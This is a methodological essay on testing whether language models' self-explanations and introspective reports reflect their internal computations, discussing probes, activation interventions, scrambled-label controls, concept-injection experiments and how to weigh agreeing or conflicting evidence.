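Here *p* is the list of probabilities with the original cue, *p*′ is the list with the other cue, and *p*\* is the list after the intervention. The angle brackets mean multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding the products.

This scale only works because changing the cue's text shifts the model's prediction. The start of the explanation therefore depends on the cue to some extent, whatever the internal tests find. But the cue is still in the text when the model explains its answer, so the model could be rereading it without reusing anything that helped produce the answer. Whether the influence passes through the internal states that Eftekharizadeh tested is still an open question.

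### Two methods that found general effects

The study used three methods to look for that influence, and each produced a number that looked favourable until Eftekharizadeh compared it with a suitable control.

Component attribution ranks parts of the model by how much of the cue's effect they carry. When Eftekharizadeh applied it to the explanation, the top 24 components recovered 2.42 times as much of the effect as a random set of the same kinds of components from the same layers. This resembled an earlier result for the answer, where the top 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of a different cue's effect, or 2.85 times as much as a random set.

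Some components matter for almost everything a model writes, however, so they can rank highly without carrying the cue. Eftekharizadeh had required a ratio of at least 2 on a separate set of questions and an average effect at least twice as large as its spread. The ratio fell to 1.85, just below its threshold, but the effect was only 0.57 times its spread. This suggests the measurement was too noisy to find a concentrated pathway, so the result is only weak evidence that there wasn't one.

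The transport method copies activations from the answer stage into the explanation stage. At first, this moved the prediction by 0.194 on the scale above, about a fifth of the effect of changing the cue. But activations from a run with the other cue moved it by 0.189. Splitting the effect into a part that both runs share and a part that depends on the cue gives:

- general effect: (0.194 + 0.189) / 2 ≈ 0.19
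- cue-specific effect: (0.189 − 0.194) / 2 ≈ −0.003

Almost all of the apparent success was therefore general. Eftekharizadeh traced it to a misalignment that had pasted activations for the cue's words onto other parts of the prompt. A corrected version used a baseline sentence of the same length in which the expert reached no conclusion. The difference between the two cases was then −0.0017 (interval −0.041 to 0.022).

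Another control used an expert who recommended an option that did not exist. Copying activations from this control produced a general effect about ten times as large as in the corrected version, and again almost no cue-specific effect. A researcher who reported only that the patch changed the explanation could have mistaken the general effect for evidence that the model had reused the recommendation.

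### A direction that encodes the cue

The third method is the most direct attempt to find the cue inside the model. For each question, Eftekharizadeh subtracted the activation with one cue from the activation with the other. The method combines many such differences to estimate how each option letter shifts the activation. Subtracting the estimate for (B) from the estimate for (D) gives a direction from recommending (B) to recommending (D).

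The estimates, made on one set of questions, accounted for 94–97% of the variation in the differences on another set, so the activations encode which option the expert recommended. To test whether the explanation uses this information, Eftekharizadeh intervened at the last token before the answer, either erasing the part of the activation along the direction or replacing it with its value from the run with the other cue.

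| Model | Variation in differences explained | Effect of erasing | Effect of replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 94% | 0.00% | −0.02% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% | 0.28% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 94% | −0.06% | 0.05% |

Each effect is a percentage of the effect of changing the cue itself. Only three were distinguishable from zero: replacing in Qwen3-8B, erasing in Llama-3.2-3B and replacing in Llama-3.2-1B. The largest was less than a third of one per cent.

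The two Llama models also show that how easily a cue's identity can be recovered from a model is a poor guide to how much the cue influences its answers. The cue changed the larger model's answers about twice as often as the smaller model's, but its identity was almost equally easy to recover from both.

### The scrambled-label control

The effect in Llama-3.2-3B looked convincing against a common control, which uses random directions with the same overall statistical pattern as the model's activations. In all three of Eftekharizadeh's runs, the cue direction had a larger effect than the random directions, and the difference was clearly greater than zero.

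Eftekharizadeh also used a stricter control, a variable-specific null, which is made by the same procedure as the test but with the identity of the variable under test removed. Here, that meant randomly scrambling the option labels for each training question and fitting a new direction to the same differences in activation. If the effect depended on which option the expert recommended, erasing the scrambled direction should have reproduced much less of it, but it reproduced 61–76%.

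Eftekharizadeh set the rule for passing before looking at the test results. The cue direction's effect had to be distinguishable from zero, and the control's effect had to be reliably less than half as large. The control's effect also had to be within 10% of the effect of changing the cue, but this excluded nothing because all the effects were so small. Llama-3.2-3B failed because of the scrambled direction, and the random direction alone would not have exposed the problem as clearly.

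A control might also have a larger effect because it changes the activations more, even when every direction has the same length. With the activation (3, 4) from the earlier example, erasing along (1, 0) removes 3, while erasing along (0, 1) removes 4. Eftekharizadeh therefore measured how far each intervention moved the activations. In Llama-3.2-3B, the scrambled edits were typically between 0.83 and 1.04 times the size of the cue edits, so a difference in size doesn't explain the failure.

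The scrambled control may be too strict, though. Scrambling assigns the differences to the wrong options, but every difference still comes from changing the expert's recommendation. Because the option labels account for about 95% of these differences, any direction built by combining the differences should lie mostly in the part of activation space that distinguishes the options. Erasing that direction may therefore remove some real information about the recommendation, which is an effect the control was meant to exclude. Reporting how much the scrambled directions overlap with this part of the space would help show how serious the problem is.

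Eftekharizadeh does acknowledge another difference between the real and scrambled versions. Scrambling each question separately creates three to four times as many distinct pairs of options in the training data. Eftekharizadeh therefore treats the control as a demanding stress test and does not claim that it isolates the cue's identity.

A steering direction can pass a scrambled-label control. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested directions for seven behaviours, such as sycophancy, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At 109 combinations of behaviour, layer and strength, the directions shifted the probability of the relevant answer by 12.4 percentage points on average. Three kinds of control had average effects near zero:

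- random directions of the same length;
- directions fitted after randomly swapping the positive and negative examples;
- random directions scaled to disturb predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount.

Neither the size of the edit nor the fitting procedure explains these directions' effect on behaviour. But the result doesn't show that Eftekharizadeh's control is equally fair. Raj added each direction to the activations, so any real information left in a scrambled direction would push behaviour the right way about as often as the wrong way and average out. Erasing a direction has the same effect whichever way it points, so leftover information in Eftekharizadeh's control would not cancel.

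### A pass with unequal edits

The fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, satisfied the rule when Eftekharizadeh replaced the part of the activation along the cue direction. The effect was distinguishable from zero and had the predicted sign. In all three runs, the scrambled control reproduced only 16–23% of the effect and the random control 1–4%.

The edit-size audit weakens this result. Eftekharizadeh's scrambled edits were only about 37% as large as the cue edits, and the random edits about 8%, so the cue edits may have had a larger effect because they were larger. If effects were proportional to edit size, the imbalance wouldn't fully explain the result, because the scrambled control would have reproduced about 37% of the effect. But larger edits may have disproportionately large effects.

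Replacing makes larger edits along some directions than others, because it changes the activation by however much the two cues differ along the chosen direction. The cue direction is designed to capture that difference, so it will usually receive a larger edit than a direction that isn't. A researcher could separate the effect of the direction from the effect of the edit's size by scaling all the edits to the same size in advance. Eftekharizadeh leaves this to another study and reports the pass alongside the imbalance in edit size, since changing the method after seeing the result would defeat the purpose of a fixed rule.

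Results from the same model show why a fixed rule and fresh data are useful. On an earlier set of questions, erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.18%, which was distinguishable from zero, while neither control's effect was. On the test questions, the effect of erasing it was −0.06% and was not distinguishable from zero. If the study had stopped at the earlier set, Eftekharizadeh could have reported a success that did not hold on the test questions.

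### Why a failure means "not established"

When an intervention fails its control, the test has found no evidence that the explanation uses the cue at that one site, with that one kind of edit. The explanation might still use the cue through a different direction, a combination of several positions, or a representation that a single direction can't capture. The cue's words also stayed in the prompt, so later computation could still use them directly after Eftekharizadeh erased the information at one token.

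Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the cue was easiest to recover, which was the second or third in the models for which the study reports it. This made a missed effect more likely, because the explanation may depend on a form of the information that appears only in later layers. Choosing the layer with the largest intervention effect would have biased the test towards finding an effect.

A failed test can be weak evidence that the explanation doesn't use the cue. Suppose an intervention has a 20% chance of passing the test if the explanation uses the cue and a 5% chance if it doesn't. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.95, or 0.84, which would lower a 50% prior probability that the explanation uses the cue to only 46%. A more sensitive test would make a failure more informative, but nobody has measured how often these interventions would detect a known case of use.

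The interventions also hardly ever changed the models' written explanations. In the first run with Llama-3.2-3B, 1,987 of 2,010 comparisons showed exactly no effect on the text. Eftekharizadeh doesn't treat this as evidence that the text is independent of the cue. The models always wrote their most probable next token, so an intervention could shift every probability slightly without changing the text.

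For a pass to be conclusive, the edits would also have to be of comparable size, and the comparison would have to isolate the variable in the claim. The study's main comparison does not isolate the cue's identity, because the expert's recommendation agrees with the answer the model has to explain when it is (B) and disagrees when it is (D). Any effect might therefore come from the agreement and have little to do with which option the expert chose.

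The study is also a preprint by a single author, and its models have only about 1 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models may explain themselves differently. The study tested only the recovered direction on the final test questions. The transport result comes from 40 development questions in Qwen3-1.7B, and the attribution method also stopped at the development stage. The internal tests combine answers the models would have chosen with answers they had to defend but would not have chosen, so they cover how a model explains an answer it is given as well as how it explains its own choice.

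A researcher could fix some of these problems by running the tests on larger models, or by analysing only the cases where the model follows the cue, if they planned this in advance. Separating the cue's identity from its agreement with the answer is harder. With the answer fixed at (B), the researcher could compare a cue for (A) with a cue for (D), since both disagree with the answer. But neither cue recommends (B), so the experiment would no longer test whether the explanation reuses the cue that produced the answer.

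## Assumptions that the three methods share

Three methods that test the same claim can all give wrong results if they share a false assumption, as apparently happened with the mesosome because of a faulty way of preparing samples. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 4*, part of an online framework for grading claims about models' internal mechanisms, counts a claim as triangulated only if methods that fail in different ways support it. The claim loses that status if someone shows that the methods share a hidden assumption. Running activation patching twice with different settings counts only as replication.

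At least six shared assumptions can affect research on self-explanations.

### The same contrasting prompts

A researcher can use the difference between a model's average activations with and without the hint both as a probe and as a steering direction. Sadeghi and Becker note that, apart from its length, this difference is the steering vector used in contrastive activation addition, a widely used method. If the researcher also measures the hint's effect on behaviour by comparing answers to the same questions with and without it, all three methods depend on the same set of prompts.

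Such prompts usually differ in more than the intended way. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared words, answer format and task framing as unintended differences that a steering direction may capture. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt pair for formality in which one prompt asks for a professional email about quarterly performance and the other asks for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. The resulting direction might represent business emails. A probe would then give high scores to business emails, steering would make the model write like one, and the model might rate its own style as more formal. The three results would agree, but they wouldn't show that the direction represents formality in general.

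Martorell and Bianchi relied on a single direction in this way in *Don't Ask*. They steered along the direction their probe read, and the ratings moved as expected in most models and for most states. As in their other study, this result doesn't show what the direction represents.

A researcher can avoid the problem by building the probe and the steering direction from different contrasts. For example, they could build the probe from questions with and without a colleague's recommendation, and the steering direction from questions with and without a textbook's. They can also test both on prompts that separate the concept from the likely confound. The study with the formality prompts tested its vectors on 50 new prompts, some of which changed the topic or the genre. Changing the genre could expose a direction that represents emails instead of formality, but changing only the topic could not.

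### Text that reveals the answer

Suppose a model reports that a colleague's recommendation in the prompt influenced it, and a probe finds the recommendation in the model's activations. This agreement does not show that the model has any access to its own activations, because anyone who read the prompt could have made the same guess.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, examined whether the text could explain several published results. One came from Ji-An and colleagues, whose method works like this:

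1. Train a probe on a model's activations for short first-person statements, some of which describe wrongdoing.
2. Use the probe's scores to sort new statements into two groups.
3. Show the model some statements with their groups, and ask it which group another statement belongs to.

In another version, the direction along which the activations varied most determined the groups. Ji-An and colleagues took success as evidence that the model can monitor its activations. But a probe for wrongdoing will usually separate a parent who told a crying baby "I love you" from one who said "I hate you", and a model can make the same distinction by judging what the parents did, without monitoring its activations.

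Singh and colleagues used a different control for each version. For the first, they shuffled the labels before training the probe, which produced an arbitrary direction that still gave every statement a definite score. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have achieved by always naming the larger group. For the second, they trained a probe on the model's representation of the words before any layer had processed them. This probe was at least as accurate as the model's own predictions.

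The relabelled control may be too demanding. A person can notice feeling anxious without being able to report an arbitrary pattern of neural activity, and a model might likewise have access only to states that play some role in its processing. The input-only probe shows that the text contained enough information, but not that the model relied on it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that other versions of the test could still reveal self-access. They conclude only that the original results can be explained without it, which is enough to undermine the inference from agreement to self-access.

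They found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who gave models questions that contradicted known facts. One prompt stated that George Auriol worked in London, when he really worked in Paris, and then asked where he worked. The researchers measured how strongly the activations represented each answer, sorted the measurements into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Singh and colleagues' input-only probe saw only two names, such as "George Auriol" and "London":

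| Model and answer | Accuracy of the model's predictions | Accuracy of the input-only probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama-3-70B, false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma-3-27B, true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-27B, false answer | 42% | 50% |

The comparison is unfair because the probe learned from about 450 examples and the model from 30. But the names clearly carried much of the information, perhaps because models handle common and rare names differently.

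Injection experiments avoid this problem, because the text is the same whether or not the researchers inject anything. Singh and colleagues tested whether models could distinguish an injection from an unusual prompt. In some trials they injected nothing but told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. When the only answers allowed were an injection or nothing, Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in 10.9% of trials with a real one, 48.5% of trials with this prompt, and none of the ordinary trials.

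They also let models choose between three answers. Llama-3.1-70B gave these replies to one version of the question:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the obsessive prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that such reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. The table mostly supports this, since the model reported prompt manipulation more often after an injection than after a real manipulation. But it also reported an injection more than twice as often after a real injection as after the obsessive prompt, so its answers carried some information about which of the two had happened, though the injection may simply have been the stronger disturbance.

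Even a report that depends on the model's activations might not be introspective in Singh and colleagues' strong sense, which requires the model to represent its own state as a state. They describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation is unusually large. This rule could detect injections reliably without representing anything about the model's processing. To distinguish such a rule from introspection, they suggest testing the model when activations are large without an intervention, and when an intervention leaves them at a normal size.

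Other researchers have designed controls that limit what a model can learn from text. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed a model's activations while keeping the visible text fixed. It scored only the first token of the reply, before the model had written anything from which it could infer the change. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) compares a model's reports with its reports after a sham intervention, its reports after a random disturbance of equal impact, and the guesses of an observer who sees only the text. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* made a similar comparison with outside observers for temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. A model wrote a sentence and judged the temperature it had used, and other models judged that temperature from the same prompt and sentence. If the first model does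 no better than the others, its judgments give no evidence of self-access.

Another solution is to plant a cause that the text can't reveal. As Singh and colleagues describe, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to choose between products for 100 imaginary people. Five attributes determined each person's choices, with random weights that never appeared in the training examples. In new conversations, the weights the model reported correlated at 0.54 with the weights that drove its choices. The correlation was 0.10 for a model without this training, so common sense about people's preferences doesn't explain the result. The model may still have learned facts about its preferences during training and recalled them later, without observing any particular decision.

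### The same output words

In the planet case, a researcher could delete the hint and count how often the model answers (B), then alter the hint's activations and measure the probability of (B). If the alteration only makes the model less likely to write the letter "B", the two results will agree even if the model's reason for choosing Saturn hasn't changed.

Yuan and Vlachos describe an intervention of this kind in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*. Llama-3.2-1B had to decide whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it, and it never recognised a contradiction. The researchers built a steering direction from the model's successes and failures. Adding it at a late layer, only on the problems with contradictions, raised accuracy on them from zero to 100%. When they also added it on 500 problems without contradictions, accuracy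 on those fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model answered "contradiction" to 298 of them.

Two controls suggest that the direction changed the answer word but not the reasoning. Directly raising the score of the word "contradiction" gave the same accuracy as steering, both on the original problems and on three other reasoning tests. Steering only at the final answer produced the whole improvement, while steering only during the written reasoning produced none.

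The fall to 40.4% is less convincing, because it may depend on the steering strength. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength fixed the contradictions without damaging other answers. But in one table they report perfect overall accuracy at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, even with steering on every problem. Accuracy fell sharply only at 1.5, the strength they selected. The finding that steering during the reasoning had no effect is better evidence, because excessive strength would not explain it.

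Their study also shows how a scrambled-label control can mislead. A direction built after scrambling the labels for success and failure also "fixed" every contradiction, whereas random directions did nothing. Yuan and Vlachos explain that the scrambled direction still pointed towards one of the two answers, which the control was meant to rule out. The same may have happened in Eftekharizadeh's study.

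In the planet case, a researcher could change which letter stands for Saturn. An intervention that affects the choice of Saturn should then affect the new letter, while one that only affects "B" should not. This precaution is especially important in studies that score a single token. The study that scored a single token to exclude the influence of earlier text asked the model which position had been disturbed. The correct position varied, so a fixed preference for one answer couldn't produce high accuracy.

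### Labels from one of the methods

Li and colleagues trained models to explain their own computations, using the results of existing methods as the correct answers. They trained three kinds of explanation:

- Feature descriptions: what kind of text activates a given direction, such as city names. Most labels came from Neuronpedia, an online collection of automatically written descriptions.
- Activation patching: whether replacing certain activations would change the output, and to what.
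- Input ablation: whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change the answer, and to what.

They wanted to know whether a model explains itself better than another model trained to explain it, which they call privileged access. The figures for features are correlations between a feature's real activity and the activity predicted from the description, and the others are the share of explanations that were right in every part:

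| Task | Model explained | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 62.7% | 14.6% |
| Removing a hint | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.2% | 33.1% |

The last row goes against the hypothesis, because Qwen explained Llama better than Llama explained itself. Li and colleagues point out that each model still explained itself better than it explained the other. One model being easier to predict can't account for both results. But Llama had hardly learned this task, since it scored 21.0% before training.

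Singh and colleagues object that this advantage follows from the architecture and isn't evidence of introspection. A model already processes activations in its own format, but another model first has to learn to translate them. Li and colleagues' data partly support this. Llama-3.1-70B had a correlation of only 0.40 when it explained the smaller model's features. When the researchers trained the translation in advance, the correlation rose to 0.45, matching the smaller model's own result. But on complete activations, Llama-3.1-70B still reached only 0.34, well below the smaller model's 0.50.

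Qwen's advantage in the patching results may come partly from guessing its answers with the same weights that produce them. When Li and colleagues removed the activation from the explainer's input, Qwen's accuracy on itself fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, which was still higher than Llama's accuracy on Qwen with the activation included. At least half of Qwen's advantage therefore didn't depend on reading the activation.

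If a model has been trained to predict patching results, then patching that confirms its reply about which activations mattered shows that the training worked, but adds little evidence that the reply is true. If patching makes a dormant pathway look like a cause, the model will have learned to make the same mistake. Suppose the model's reply matches the patching result 90% of the time, whether or not that result is right. For someone who already knows the patching result, the model's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so it is no further evidence that the result is right.

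A model can do better than its labels if their errors are random, because such errors tend to cancel out over many examples. Llama's descriptions predicted the activity of new features slightly better than Neuronpedia's, with a correlation of 0.45 against 0.43. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that had received the lowest score, and attributed only 27% to failures by the explainer and many of the others to faulty labels. Systematic errors would not cancel out, so the model would learn them.

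The training is less worrying when the label directly records what the explanation claims. Removing a hint and checking whether the answer changes directly tests whether the answer depended on the hint. Before training, Qwen predicted a change in only 0.4% of cases, although the answer changed in about half. With training, its score for this prediction rose from 53.2 to 73.4 out of 100. If Qwen's predictions later agreed with the same test, that would be good evidence that it can predict the hint's effect, but much weaker evidence for a claim about which internal activations carried that effect.

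A researcher can check a trained model's explanations independently by using a method that played no part in the training, or by testing cases where the training method is known to fail. Planting the causes, as Plunkett and colleagues did, also helps because the researcher then knows which reports are right. When they trained GPT-4o on examples of accurate reports, it also became better at reporting preferences they had not planted, and the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71.

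### One judge for several kinds of evidence

Researchers often use a language model to judge text that is too varied for a simple count. Suppose one such judge picks out the examples of a model relying on a colleague that a researcher uses to train a probe. The same judge also decides whether an explanation acknowledges the colleague's influence, and whether steering makes the model rely on the colleague more. If the judge mistakes any mention of the colleague for reliance, that error can make all three lines of evidence agree. Young's experiments with hints showed how much the criterion matters, because different judging methods gave the same replies very different scores.

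Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as a judge to compare the explainers' descriptions with Neuronpedia's, and people agreed with its verdict in 81.25% of 200 sampled cases. If every disagreement was the judge's mistake, two judges with this error rate and unrelated errors would both be wrong in about 3.5% of cases, while a single judge that made the same mistakes in both lines of evidence would be wrong about both in nearly 19%.

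Their second measure, the correlation between predicted and real activity, doesn't use the judge. It uses another model, called a simulator, to predict the activity from the description, and the researchers trained the simulator on Neuronpedia's labels. The simulator might therefore predict activity better from descriptions in Neuronpedia's style than from equally good ones in a different style. Comparing the predictions with real activity limits this problem, but the two measures are less independent than they seem.

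A judge can also affect an experiment whose results are only numbers. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi took their steering strengths from an earlier validation that used a judge, so a mistake in that validation could have carried over to their ratings experiment.

Using judges from different developers would help, although they may have learned similar mistakes from similar training data. Researchers can also hide from the judge which condition produced each text and ask people to check a sample. That sample should include cases where the lines of evidence agree, because checking only disagreements would miss a mistake that affected every line of evidence.

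### Settings chosen because the results agree

A probe needs a layer, an intervention needs a layer and a strength, and a behavioural test needs a threshold for what counts as a change. A researcher who tries many combinations and reports only the one where the methods agree may have found a coincidence. Singh and colleagues tried 10 layers and 5 strengths for Llama-3.1-70B, which makes 50 combinations. If each combination had an independent 5% chance of a false agreement, the chance of at least one would be

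1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

Neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, so the real chance would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

For each model, Singh and colleagues took the combination at which it detected injections most accurately, reran it with more samples, and reported the result. This choice favoured the models, so it strengthens the finding that they could not reliably distinguish injections from prompts, though it would have weakened a claim that they could. The researchers also published results for two wordings of each question, so readers can see how much the wording mattered.

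A choice of setting can also produce a failure, as the steering strength may have done in Yuan and Vlachos's study.

Eftekharizadeh guarded against selection by dividing the questions into three sets: one for developing the methods, one for choosing settings such as the layer, and one for a single final test. Eftekharizadeh also reports all three methods, including the two that never reached the final test, because a researcher who keeps discarding failed methods will eventually find one that seems to work. An effect on the second set can disappear on the third, as it did with the smallest Llama model discussed earlier. Readers can't detect such selection from one agreeing result, so researchers need to fix their settings in advance or publish the results for every setting they tried.

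### Which methods each assumption connects

The following table is this reference's own analysis. It lists the assumption most likely to mislead each pair of methods in the planet case, treating the self-explanation as evidence alongside the other three:

| Pair | Shared assumption | How both could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Probe and activation intervention | The contrasting prompts differ only in the recommendation | One direction represents the length of the prompt, and the researcher uses it for both |
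| Behavioural test and probe | The contrasting prompts differ only in the recommendation | Both respond to the extra mention of Saturn |
| Behavioural test and activation intervention | A change in the answer letter reflects a change in the choice of planet | Both change how readily the model writes "B" |
| Self-explanation and probe | The prompt alone could not have produced the report | Both follow the words of the hint |
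| Self-explanation and activation intervention | The labels used to train the model were correct | The model repeats an error of the patching method |
| Self-explanation and behavioural test | The judge can recognise reliance on a hint | The judge counts any mention of the colleague in either text |
| Any pair | The researcher did not choose settings for their agreement | The results agree by chance at the reported setting |

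### Whether partial dependence matters

One could reply that this standard is too strict. All tests of a language model share something, even if it is only the software that splits text into tokens. Kuorikoski and Marchionni hold that errors can be more or less independent, and Stegenga and Menon hold that a shared assumption does no harm if it is well established. On this view, Mechanistic Validity should not downgrade a claim merely because the methods supporting it share an assumption.

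The reply is right in principle, but even slight dependence between the methods can substantially weaken the combined evidence. In the earlier calculation with three methods, an artefact in 1% of cases halved the combined likelihood ratio. Researchers therefore need to estimate how much of the agreement a shared assumption could explain. One way is to divide the control's effect by the effect under test, as Eftekharizadeh did.

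The reply works well for the assumption about output words, because researchers can test that assumption easily. In a constructed example, an intervention reduces the probability of Saturn by 30 percentage points when Saturn is option (B) and by 24 points when it is any other option. The letter explains about 6 of the 30 points, a ratio of 0.2, and the other 24 still support the claim that the intervention affects the choice of Saturn. In Yuan and Vlachos's experiment, directly raising the score of one word reproduced the whole improvement, so the ratio was 1 and none of the improvement was left unexplained.

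The reply is less helpful for the assumption about the prompt's text. The text could account for all of the models' success, but the input-only probes don't show how much of the text the models used, so subtracting a probe's accuracy from a model's would not measure the model's self-access. The dependence may well be partial, but these experiments can't show that it is.

The injection experiment with three answers allows an estimate of the likelihood ratio. Llama-3.1-70B reported an injection 3.4 times as often after a real one as in ordinary trials, but only 2.3 times as often as after the obsessive prompt. The ratio is 2.3 for a researcher deciding whether an injection or an unusual prompt caused the report. The report is still evidence of an injection, but weaker evidence than the comparison with ordinary trials suggests.

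## What to conclude when the methods disagree

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 64 layers, and asked the model whether it had detected an injection. Its most likely answer was no, but when they applied the model's output step to its intermediate layers, those layers favoured yes. The two methods supported opposite conclusions about the same claim, which is a case of discordance.

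### A denial that carried almost no information

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the injection before they asked about it:

1. While the model processes a short first exchange, add the vector for a concept, such as "truth", at layers 21 to 42.
2. Remove the vector and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought in its previous message.
3. Start its reply with "The answer is" and record the probability that the next word is "yes".

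The text is the same with and without an injection, and the injection has ended by the time the model answers. Any difference in its answers must therefore come from stored results of earlier computation that the model reuses.

| Prompt | Probability of "yes" without an injection | Probability of "yes" after an injection |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| The question with an added document | 0.8% | 39.9% |

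The document explained how earlier internal states can reach later computation and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's study. The conference abstract of *Latent Introspection* describes the document as accurate information about introspection, while the paper's current version describes it as arguing that AI introspection is possible. Such a document might simply make a model more likely to say yes, but false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

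These figures explain most of the apparent conflict, because adding the document to the prompt made the same question a much better test. Without the document, the probability of an answer other than yes was 99.7% after an injection and 99.8% otherwise. A denial therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.999, so it is almost worthless as evidence that there was no injection. With the document, a denial has a ratio of about 0.61 and a yes has a ratio of about 50.

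Signals in the intermediate layers can also be hard to interpret. The signal here emerged at around layer 48, peaked at layers 58 to 62 and fell sharply in the last two or three layers. It might mean that the model detected the injection, or that the injection disturbs its answers whenever it is unsure. After injections, the model's final answers to simple factual questions barely changed, but its answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved towards yes by up to 25.8 percentage points. With several of the prompts, these answers moved more than the answers about injection did.

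The researchers also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine. They measured mutual information, or how much the model's choice reduces uncertainty about the concept. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The model reached 0.61 bits without the document, 1.05 with it, and 1.66 with the best of 24 prompts. With that prompt, a reading from layer 62 identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never "cats" or "bread". Random noise would not produce this pattern. Lederman and Mahowald object that such readings show only that an injection's effects persist, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

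The document does not help every model. In Llama-3.3-70B, it lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, where chance is 50%. The researchers also did not alter the final layers to find out what weakens the signal. Their results show that the default question was a poor test and that the activations carried information about the injection. It is still unclear whether the model recognised it as an injection.

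### Stegenga's objection

Here the conflict mostly disappeared once the researchers knew how informative a denial was. In *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, Stegenga (2009) doubts that scientists can usually resolve conflicts this easily. He claims that evidence from different methods rarely agrees, and that robustness is then "worse than useless", because using several methods created the problem.

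Stegenga distinguishes two kinds of discordance. Evidence is inconsistent if one result supports a claim and another supports its negation. It is incongruent if the results are so different in kind that scientists need further assumptions to say whether they conflict. Tests of self-explanations often give incongruent results. For example, a behavioural test might show that the answer changed in 30% of runs, a probe might give a score of 2.1, and an intervention might lower the probability of (B) by 12 points.

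Stegenga's main example is influenza. Clinicians believed that it spread only by close contact, because outbreaks did not spread over long distances and staff rarely caught it from patients they had not closely cared for. Some virologists thought it could travel through the air, citing mathematical models and a grounded aeroplane on which one passenger had infected many others. Health authorities had to choose between cheap surgical masks and expensive fitted ones that filter the air. The UK Department of Health appealed to the "balance of evidence", but Stegenga complains that it never specified how to balance the evidence.

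Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that scientists need a plausible account of how the phenomenon produces each kind of data, not a theory that translates every result into a common language. Preferably, they would also change the phenomenon experimentally and see whether the measurements change together. In the planet case, a researcher could vary the colleague's confidence from "it might be (B)" to "it is certainly (B)". If the behavioural effect, the probe's score and the effect of the intervention all rise with that confidence, the researcher has some reason to think that they track the same thing, even though they have different units.

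Kuorikoski and Marchionni argue that the same reasoning applies to negative results as to positive ones when methods disagree. The difficulty is deciding how much weight to give each. Scientists should be only as confident in a conclusion as they are in the weights they give the methods, and should suspend judgement if they cannot compare the methods at all. But scientists who cannot compare the methods could not have claimed any support from agreement either. This answers Stegenga's objection better than a general defence of varied evidence would, because it shows that the weighting problem also arises when methods agree.

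### How much a negative result should count

The constructed example with three methods shows why the weights matter. Each positive result has a likelihood ratio of 4, and each negative result has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. If the behavioural test and the probe are positive but the intervention is negative, the combined ratio is 4 × 4 × 0.25 = 4, which raises the probability that the hint produced the answer from 0.30 to 0.63.

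If the intervention instead often misses real effects, so that a negative result has a ratio of 0.84, as in the earlier example of a failed test, the same three results have a combined ratio of about 13.5 and the probability is 0.85. A researcher who doesn't know which description fits the intervention should report the range from 0.63 to 0.85. Weighing results this way also gives most of the influence to the more reliable method, which Hudson prefers, without discarding the others.

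Good methods will disagree often. With three conditionally independent methods that are each right 80% of the time, the probability that they do not all give the same result is

1 − 0.8³ − 0.2³ = 0.48

This probability is the same whether the claim is true or false. Stegenga may therefore be right that disagreement is common, but a single disagreement need not mean that anything is wrong with the methods. Disagreements need an explanation if they keep occurring in the same direction, or much more often than expected from the methods' error rates.

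### Mistakes, noise and bias

*Persistent Evidential Discordance* (Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros, 2024) distinguishes three causes of disagreement: one-off mistakes, random noise and systematic bias. Scientists can find mistakes by checking their work and reduce noise by collecting more data. Neither step removes systematic bias, so Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros think bias is the most likely explanation when disagreement persists.

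They illustrate this with the physicist Joseph Weber, who claimed in 1969 to have detected gravitational waves. He looked for simultaneous vibrations in two separate aluminium bars. In one comparison with another university's bar he found a strong effect, but because of confusion over time zones, the recordings he compared had been made four hours apart. Correcting this mistake did not end the dispute. Other laboratories failed to find the waves, but they used different sensors and a different statistical method for detecting a signal. Critics also calculated that Weber's results implied that the universe was losing energy implausibly fast. Physicists eventually detected gravitational waves in 2015, with a new kind of instrument.

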